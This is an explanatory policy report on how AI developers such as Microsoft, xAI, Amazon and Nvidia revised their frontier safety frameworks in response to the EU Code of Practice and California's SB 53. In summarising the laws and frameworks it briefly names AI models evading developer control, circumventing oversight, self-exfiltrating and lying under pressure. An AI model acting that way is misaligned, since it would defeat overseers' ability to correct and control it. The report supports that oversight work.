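# How AI developers rewrote their safety frameworks for the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

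## What do the EU Code and SB 53 require a safety framework to say?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises further safeguards, and describe the tests for whether a model has reached them. Many also commit the developer to hold a model back until the safeguards are ready.

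AI developers first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. Nine of them contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

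Two laws have since turned the voluntary document into a required one. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) gives them a way to show that they do so. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework and keep to it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the companies' own frameworks as a source and point of reference for legislation, and SB 53 supports this description. The legislature declares in the statute that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public (*California SB 53 September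 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws).

### Dates, coverage and signatories

The Code was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the next twelve months as a grace period in which new models had to comply from the first day, but the Commission could not yet demand information, order a recall or take other enforcement action. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

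The EU's grace period ended on 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Its AI Office handles this enforcement and can also request technical documentation and run its own evaluations (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

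SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is one whose training uses more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

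The EU sets its compute line ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. The line is only a presumption, and the AI Office may exempt a model above it or include one below it (METR 2026, an update of Kodama and Chen 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the compute line might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

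The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of them probably don't need a framework, since the safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign any of the Code but is still bound by the Act. Under Article 55, a provider outside the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

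### The ten items in SB 53

An SB 53 framework deals with catastrophic risk, and the statute defines the term narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
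- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a person done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is already public in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in share prices as damage.

Section 22757.12(a) obliges a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish on its website a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. In the statute's order, the developer must describe:

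1. how it works national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework;
2. how it defines and assesses the thresholds that tell it whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, with several tiers of threshold if it chooses;
3. how it applies mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. how it reviews the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, when it decides whether to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company;
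5. how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations;
6. how it revisits and updates the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update, and how it decides that a modified model has changed enough to need a new public report;
7. how it secures unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or insiders;
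8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, such as a death that follows from a loss of control over a model;
9. how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out these processes;
10. how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

Items 4 and 10 apply even to models that have not been released to the public. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

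The statute sets no minimum for any of the ten subjects. A framework that explained why the developer hired no outside assessors would arguably cover item 5. But a large developer must follow its own framework, and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. The same penalty applies if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless it spoke in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's critique, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

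A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developer took to follow the framework. Outsiders can compare the report with the framework and look for gaps.

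SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material", so the developer initially decides which changes need a justification. The statute also does not forbid loosening a framework, which means changing it so that the developer has to do less or has more discretion. A developer could remove a commitment, publish its reason within 30 days, and from then on be held only to the revised framework. No law required developers to publish such reasons when the frameworks were voluntary.

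Other states are following. METR reports that New York's RAISE Act will require a more detailed framework from 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will require a yearly independent audit, from 1 January 2028, of whether a large developer wrote, published and followed its framework. The auditor will not have to judge whether the models are safe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, lists implementing and updating a framework as one of four measures that recur across American state bills and international rules.

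### The Code's Safety and Security chapter

The Code's chapter is much longer than SB 53's list. It has ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures, along with a glossary and four appendices. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Commitment 1 obliges signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. The glossary gives that phrase a demanding sense, the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Measure 1.1 then fixes the contents. Besides a high-level description of how the signatory assesses and mitigates systemic risk, the framework must contain:

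- the trigger points in a model's life, such as a given amount of training compute, at which the signatory runs lighter evaluations, with reasons for choosing them;
- the signatory's risk acceptance criteria, meaning the tests a model must pass before the signatory treats its risk as acceptable, and the mitigations that each risk tier calls for;
- estimates of when the signatory expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached;
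- whether, and by what process, outside actors such as governments influence the decision to proceed with a model;
- the allocation of responsibility for systemic risk within the company;
- the process for updating the framework.

SB 53 has no counterpart to the forecasts or to the item on outside influence.

Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to consider four risks, which Appendix 1.4 defines. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk means enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by lowering the barriers for malicious actors. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception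 or personalised targeting. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

The Code and SB 53 therefore overlap only partly. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no category for manipulation. It covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, while the Code also covers a model that helps a human attacker. A framework written for SB 53 alone could leave out the ordinary case of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit software flaws.

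Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to define measurable risk tiers, based on model capabilities, for each of the four named risks. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and justify why this ensures that they are. It must also include a safety margin for what the assessment may have missed, such as capabilities that improve after testing, abilities that the evaluations failed to elicit, and ways users get around safeguards.

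Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations, and repeat the assessment. Item 4 of SB 53 covers the same decision but only requires a developer to describe how it reviews the evidence before deploying, and the statute does not prohibit the deployment.

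The signatory still chooses its own tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows one way to do this. The version of 13 August 2025 is written from the standpoint of a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the Code. Its cyber tier begins when a model succeeds half the time at offensive hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer must have security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of users who want advanced cyber functions, monitor for criminal use, and do its best to prevent harmful outputs through training and filtering.

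Another tier covers AI research. A model reaches it if it succeeds half of the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or if it more than doubles the speed of human researchers. For harmful manipulation, METR inserted a bracketed instruction to define a measurable tier. METR noted that the Code doesn't prescribe any of these tiers and that the mitigations METR listed might not be sufficient.

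METR's revised *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 18 November, adds SB 53 to its sources and includes a key showing which passages came from which law. The new table of contents has entries for reports on internal use, which correspond to California's quarterly summaries, and for a changelog, which comes from the Code. METR also added a disclaimer that it did not believe the text was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Since Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art framework, METR was in effect warning developers that copying its text would not make them compliant.

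The Code goes into similar detail on subjects that SB 53 covers in a line. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed or an early search has found nobody qualified. Measure 6.1 requires a stated security goal that names the attackers the signatory defends against. These must include insiders and non-state attackers. The glossary counts AI models that try to copy themselves out as insiders, and it describes non-state attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks.

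For governance, Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing how systemic risk is managed, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management is adequate. A large signatory is presumed to comply if it meets a set of conditions, one of which is that the executive who supports and monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that Measure 8.1 needed more clarification than the rest of Commitment 8, and gave providers a checklist. It was published on 28 October 2026, more than a year after signatories had to start writing these allocations into their frameworks.

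### Revisions and the public summary

Measure 1.3 of the EU Code requires signatories to keep the framework up to date and at least state-of-the-art. Every update must carry a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the text changed. SB 53 requires a justification only for material modifications, so only the Code requires an explanation for a small rewording.

The Code also requires signatories to carry out a formal framework assessment within 12 months of placing a model on the market. A company must do this sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or its own adherence to it. A serious incident or a change in how the company develops models could provide such grounds. In the assessment, the company must consider whether the framework suits the models it expects to have over the next 12 months.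 It must also record any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them, and set out a plan to remedy any that could recur.

Much of this stays out of public view. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office unredacted access to the framework, and to each update, within five business days of its internal approval. Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish only a summarised version (the public summary), and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary if all its models count as similarly safe or safer than a reference model, meaning one that has already passed the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared.

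SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the framework itself, not just a summary. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A public summary that satisfies the Code may therefore not satisfy SB 53. A summary is also weaker evidence of what a company changed, because a commitment can be removed from the summary but remain in the full text held by the AI Office, or vice versa.

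### One threshold under both regimes

Suppose a developer's framework sets a single threshold for biological weapons, which a model meets if it can significantly help someone with basic scientific training make one. The framework describes how the developer tests for this ability and which safeguards apply once a model has it. A new model then meets the threshold.

Under SB 53, the developer has described its approach to thresholds and mitigations, as items 2 and 3 require, and must now apply the safeguards it described. SB 53 does not require it to set a higher threshold or show that the safeguards are strong enough. The same text does not satisfy Measure 4.1 of the Code, which requires a second, measurable tier that the model has not reached, and an argument, with a safety margin, that the safeguards make the risk acceptable at the tier it has already reached.

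This situation had already arisen when the Code's duties began. METR's August text says the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had determined, as a precaution, that those models may have reached their equivalents of such a threshold. It adds that a company in that position must define a second tier, and suggests one for models that could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme.

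## Who revised a framework, when, and how can a revision be tied to a law?

Most of the largest developers already had a framework when the Code appeared on 10 July 2025, or issued one within weeks. *Indicator Risk Identification* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares five of these frameworks with the Code. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were a few months old when the Code appeared. Meta issued its version four days after the Code, xAI in August and Google DeepMind in September. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) and the frameworks of Amazon and Cohere, a Canadian developer, date from February 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the chipmaker Nvidia's approach, which applies from August 2025.

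Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major developer to publish a plan for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Microsoft issued a revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) the following February. OpenAI (2026) announced its own compliance framework, also called the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026.

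The dates of two revisions are less certain. Future AGI (2026), a software vendor, dates an update of Google DeepMind's framework to 17 April 2026, but calls it version 3.0, the number Google DeepMind had already given its September text. Meta probably published the second version of its framework, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in the first half of 2026. METR still listed the old version in December 2025, and by July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counted Meta among five developers that had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and EU deadlines approached.

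| Date | Developer | Document | Relation to SB 53 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, version 1 | Earlier than both |
| February 2025 | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Earlier than both |
| February 2025 | Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Earlier than both |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Earlier than both |
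| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Earlier than both |
| 14 July 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Four days after the Code |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework | 18 days after the EU duties began |
| August 2025 | Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Same month as the EU duties began |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | A week before Newsom signed SB 53 |
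| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | Written for SB 53 |
| December 2025 | xAI | Revised framework | In the month before SB 53 took effect |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, revised | Names both, and New York's RAISE Act |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Anthropic gave other reasons |
| 17 April 2026 (uncertain) | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, updated | Between deadlines |
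| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI ties it to both |
| June 2026 | xAI | Revised framework | One to two months before EU enforcement |
| 2026 (uncertain) | Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | Unclear |

### Do the dates cluster?

Three deadlines could have prompted revisions: the start of the EU duties on 2 August 2025, of SB 53 on 1 January 2026, and of EU enforcement on 2 August 2026. The revisions seem to cluster in August 2025, late December 2025, and May and June 2026.

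There are too few documents to tell from their dates whether developers timed revisions to the deadlines. Eleven documents in the table are dated between July 2025 and August 2026, and five of them appeared within a month of one of the three deadlines. Those months around the deadlines make up about 44% of the period, so about five of the eleven would fall there by chance. A longer window before August 2026 would include OpenAI's and xAI's latest documents, but choosing a window to fit the dates would provide little evidence of a link.

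The timing is stronger evidence of a law's influence for the two documents that developers wrote separately from their voluntary frameworks, because a developer has little reason to write a second framework unless someone requires it. Anthropic published its compliance framework 13 days before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its own about nine weeks before EU enforcement began.

The latest framework version with a known date is xAI's, from June 2026. Another group of revisions may follow around the turn of the year, when frameworks from December 2025 and January 2026 come due for their first yearly review under SB 53 and the RAISE Act takes effect.

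### Four kinds of evidence

Developers revised their frameworks before any law required it. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped a promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Some experts welcomed the new text's clearer risk categories, while others objected to the change. Microsoft had promised to review its framework every six months, and Amazon at least once a year. Some of the revisions in the table would therefore have happened anyway, so a revision's date alone doesn't show that a law caused it.

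The strongest evidence tying a revision to a law is a statement from the developer. In a change log appended to its February 2026 framework, Microsoft described the revision as a "one year update following finalization of" the Code, the RAISE Act and SB 53. It changed how often it reviews the framework "to align with regulatory obligations", and it aligned the framework's scope with that of the regulations. But it changed how often it repeats its in-depth tests of a model to match "emerging industry standards", so a revision prompted by a law can include changes made for other reasons.

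OpenAI said that its new document explains how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", including SB 53 and the Code, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. This is good evidence that the laws caused OpenAI to write the document, but much weaker evidence that they changed what OpenAI does. A company may also prefer to blame a law for a change it wanted to make, so statements like this need to be read with care.

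Copied wording is the next best evidence that a revision responded to a law. In 2026 Microsoft added loss of control to the risks it tracks and defined it as a state in which a model "can no longer be reliably directed, modified, or shut down". The Code's definition uses the same three verbs in the same order. Microsoft's definition of harmful manipulation, as the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale", is also close to the Code's. Other new passages follow SB 53. Microsoft now commits to publishing "material revisions" within 30 days and to showing how the framework aligns with international, national or "industry consensus" standards. None of this wording was in the February 2025 version, so Microsoft must have added it after legislators and the Code's drafters had settled on it. The wording shows that whoever revised the text was working from the laws, but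 it doesn't show whether Microsoft's engineers changed their practice, since a lawyer can describe an old practice in new words.

A new passage on a subject that a law requires is a weaker sign of the law's influence when it is in the developer's own words. Google signed the Code, which requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold, using its own definition, for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. It credited collaboration with outside experts and lessons from using earlier versions. The Code may still have influenced the addition, because few developers covered the subject. Of the twelve developers in METR's December 2025 comparison, only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed manipulation among the threats their frameworks address.

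This kind of evidence is hard to interpret because existing industry practice also influenced the rules. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the Code's safety measures with practices companies already followed. A new passage on biological weapons is therefore weak evidence of SB 53's effect, since nearly every framework had one before the law. A forecast of when a model will reach the next risk tier would be much stronger evidence of the Code's effect, because only the Code requires one.

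A release date near a deadline is the weakest evidence that a law prompted a revision. xAI issued its framework 18 days after the EU duties began, and it had signed the Code's safety chapter. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older list of published frameworks, still marked xAI's entry as a draft, so a finished version was due regardless of the EU deadline.

Microsoft's revision shows why this order matters. Its change log and borrowed wording make it the best-documented case of legal influence among all the revisions, but its date alone would suggest that the framework's first anniversary prompted it. Microsoft published it in February 2026, a month or more after SB 53 took effect and almost six months before EU enforcement.

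Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month, but the reasons it gave did not involve SB 53 or the Code. It said that the update reflected its current understanding of AI. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, was more specific. CNN (2026) reported that he told Time that stopping training models would not have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". CNN took him to mean that the change was about safety more than competition, though his argument depends on what competitors do. Anthropic had already published a separate document for California's law, so it could rewrite its voluntary policy without changing that document.

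### Tightening, loosening and rewording

Classifying a change requires comparing what the developer must do under the old and new passages. The change is a tightening if the developer must do more or has less choice about whether and when to do it, and a loosening if the reverse is true. If neither the developer's duties nor its discretion have changed, the change is only a rewording. For example, Microsoft replaced "tracked capability" with "tracked high-risk capability" throughout its framework without changing any duty.

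A small change in wording can matter more than a long addition. In 2025 Microsoft wrote that its test results and an assessment of outside risk factors "then inform" its decision on how dangerous a model is. In 2026 it wrote that they "may also inform" the decision. This loosens the framework because Microsoft no longer commits to considering the outside factors. Adding a heading does not make a framework stricter until the developer puts a test or a duty under it.

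Changes of scope are harder to classify, because they may bring some models under the framework while removing others. Such a change is best labelled "mixed", with a note of which models it affects. If a developer has two frameworks, a sentence deleted from one may remain in the other, so both need checking before the deletion counts as a loosening.

### Microsoft

Under its framework, Microsoft first screens a model with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier abilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply and rates it as low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. Microsoft may release a model rated high or critical only after safeguards have lowered the rating to medium or low.

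The 2026 revision left this structure alone and changed much of what surrounds it.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities tracked | CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation | Tightening, but without thresholds |
| Models screened | Those expected to have frontier capabilities, and all above 10^26 operations | Those covered by frontier-model laws, and some fine-tuned models | Mixed |
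| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the model's risk profile | Loosening |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Loosening |
| Publication of updates | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days, for all material revisions | Tightening |
| Outside evaluators | Involved "as appropriate" | Involved in ways suited to the model's risk; staff independent of the model's developers decide | Slight tightening |
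| Thresholds for CBRN, cyber and autonomy | Four levels each | The same | None |
| Pause if a risk can't be mitigated | Development and deployment | The same | None |

Microsoft's framework doesn't define levels from low to critical for the two new capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so the deeper assessment has no scale for rating a model on them. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for both and how to set risk acceptance criteria. It may have given the AI Office a fuller version, but the public text lacks the measurable tiers that Measure 4.1 of the Code requires.

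Microsoft's new rule on which models to screen adds some models but could leave out others. The rule refers to "applicable laws", and the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of Microsoft's old one, so more models now qualify on compute alone. The rule also adds models that Microsoft fine-tunes, including other companies' models, if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. But Microsoft dropped its old requirement to screen any model that it expected to have frontier capabilities, however little compute went into it. A small but unusually capable model could now go unscreened unless a law covers it. Microsoft's commitment would also shrink if legislators raised their compute thresholds, even if Microsoft didn't revise its framework.

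Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly reviews is the clearest case of a law prompting a developer to loosen its framework. Microsoft chose the six-monthly schedule when the framework was voluntary, and cited SB 53 as the reason for changing it. But SB 53 sets yearly reviews only as a minimum, so Microsoft could have kept holding two a year.

Ending the deeper six-monthly assessments matters more for safety, because a model can become more capable after release as users and developers find better ways to prompt it and connect it to tools. Microsoft still screens models at least every six months, which might catch such a gain, but the screening measures general abilities rather than dangerous ones.

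Smaller changes also both added and removed commitments. Microsoft added a screening after post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's behaviour. It also committed to modelling how each tracked risk could lead to harm, and to investigating serious incidents and reporting them to regulators as appropriate. But it removed a sentence about automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. That sentence had committed Microsoft to such monitoring only "as appropriate", so the loss is slight.

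The public text has no forecast of when Microsoft's models will reach a higher tier, although the Code requires one in the framework. It also doesn't separately address catastrophic risk from Microsoft's internal use of its models, the tenth item that SB 53 requires frameworks to address. The second gap matters if SB 53 covers Microsoft. Brookings, a think tank, estimated that the law applies to five to eight companies, including Microsoft.

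### Amazon and Nvidia

Amazon doesn't appear to have revised its framework. In a transparency report for the OECD in November 2025, it still linked to the February 2025 text. In January 2026, Amazon's Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) used the same framework to evaluate Nova 2.0 Lite, one of its most capable reasoning models, and tested for the same three risks. Amazon had promised to revisit the framework at least annually and to update it "as necessary". It may have done its first review, due in February 2026, and decided to change nothing.

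The three risks are CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research, and Amazon set a single threshold for each. A model crosses the CBRN threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. The AI research threshold is much higher than most, since a model must be able to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous new models. If a model crosses any threshold, Amazon will not release it to the public without adequate safeguards.

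Amazon's framework fits both laws poorly. It doesn't cover harmful manipulation or loss of control, and its promise to withhold a model applies to public release, not to use inside Amazon. Amazon signed the whole Code, so it may have given the AI Office a fuller version. SB 53 would require Amazon to publish a framework that covers internal use, but only if one of its models has passed the law's compute threshold.

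Nvidia's framework also has no known revision since August 2025. Simkin and colleagues describe a general method for assessing AI products and apply it to frontier models too. Nvidia first puts a product in one of five categories based on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. For riskier products, it then scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying scores for likelihood, severity and how hard the hazard is to detect or predict. A frontier model falls into the highest category and needs approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee. If Nvidia uses technical controls to restrict the model to a well-defined use that it has tested, the model can drop a category, and a business unit head can approve it instead.

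The timing, which coincides with the start of the EU duties, is weak evidence of legal influence. Simkin and colleagues attribute future updates to new findings, emerging threats and advances in the industry. But they use the EU's term "systemic risks", and three of the four hazards they list resemble risks named in the Code: cyber offence, CBRN, and persuasion and manipulation. The fourth is large-scale discrimination, and they omit loss of control, which the Code also names.

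Nvidia also states that it has no frontier models in development. This claim depends on its definition of a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Nvidia has since announced a coalition of AI companies to build open frontier models, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models*. The coalition's first project is a base model that Nvidia is developing with Mistral. Nvidia has not published a new framework to go with it.

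### Mistral, Cohere and smaller developers

Mistral, the French developer, has no known public framework to revise. It promised one at the Seoul summit in 2024, but METR listed it among the companies that had not published one, and it was still missing from METR's list of companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Mistral signed the Code, but the safety chapter may not apply to its models and doesn't always require a public summary. If Mistral has given the AI Office a framework, outsiders can't compare it with anything.

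Cohere's framework has no known revision since February 2025. Cohere deals mainly with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and METR did not count it among the nine developers with capability thresholds. Three other frameworks on METR's list also have no known revision: those of Magic, a start-up that builds coding models; Naver, a South Korean internet company; and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi.

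The frameworks of Magic, G42 and Naver cover some of the same risks as the laws. Magic lists cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication and biological weapons, G42 lists biological weapons and cyberattacks, and Naver covers loss of control and misuse. All three companies published their frameworks before the Code appeared, so the overlap is not evidence that the laws influenced them.

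Other companies have published nothing comparable. METR's older list of Seoul signatories without a framework also included 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM, which signed the Code, had summarised its existing governance practices but had not written a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison with the Code included three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), but had no framework to list for any of them.

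## What did xAI change in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026?

xAI has revised its framework three times since it issued a first draft in February 2025. It took wording from SB 53 for the December 2025 revision and from the Code for the June 2026 one, so its texts show how each law affected the same document.

### The February draft and the August 2025 version

The first version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI grouped the risks under two headings, malicious use and loss of control, and proposed eleven thresholds, all of them placeholders. For the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, xAI entered "X%" and suggested 15%, which is below expert virologists' average of 22.1%. xAI promised an update within three months.

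xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, about six months after the February draft. xAI had by then agreed to sign the Code's safety chapter, but the framework doesn't mention the Code. The only possible sign of its influence is the term "risk acceptance criteria", which xAI used for its release tests. The Code's drafters also used the term, and it was missing from the February draft. This is weak evidence, because risk managers in other industries use the term too.

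xAI set two such criteria for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set of biology and chemistry queries, which xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- It must have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure.

Both criteria measure how a model behaves, whereas a capability threshold measures what it can do. As a model gets better at biology, each restricted answer it gives becomes more useful to an attacker, but xAI's limit stays at 1 in 20. xAI set no numerical limit for cyberattacks. Outside testers had found its models weaker than human professionals at realistic offensive tasks, so it relied on training the models to refuse.

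Setting two real limits was stricter than leaving eleven placeholders, but xAI weakened other passages. In February it wrote that safeguards were adequate "only if" Grok scored within the thresholds. In August it wrote that the need for certain safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results. It had also promised that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat of serious harm, but now said that it "may notify" them if it judged this warranted. It dropped a promise to have qualified outside red teams try to defeat Grok's safeguards, contrary to the Code, which requires independent testing in most cases.

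xAI also kept a clause that let it set a criterion aside. For some kinds of release, it said, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that might help defenders more than attackers. The August version narrowed this example from a general release to a release to "certain trusted parties", which was a slight tightening.

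### December 2025: additions for SB 53

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) dates from 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI took the new title from the statute, which calls the required document a "frontier AI framework", and declared on the first page that the framework complies with SB 53. Most of the rest repeats the August text word for word. A footnote and a page number from the August version have ended up in the middle of a sentence about a biology benchmark, so whoever prepared the revision apparently pasted in the old text and added to it.

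Almost every addition matches something in SB 53.

| What xAI added in December 2025 | Matching part of SB 53 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| The statute's definition of catastrophic risk, in place of "more than one hundred deaths" or over $1 billion in damage | Definition | Mixed |
| Yearly review of named standards: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and Frontier Model Forum practices | Item 1 | Slight tightening |
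| Review of benchmark results and mitigations before deployment | Item 4 | Tightening |
| Updates to the framework before major new capabilities launch and after incidents | Item 6 | Tightening |
| Encryption of model weights, access controls and real-time monitoring | Item 7 | Slight tightening |
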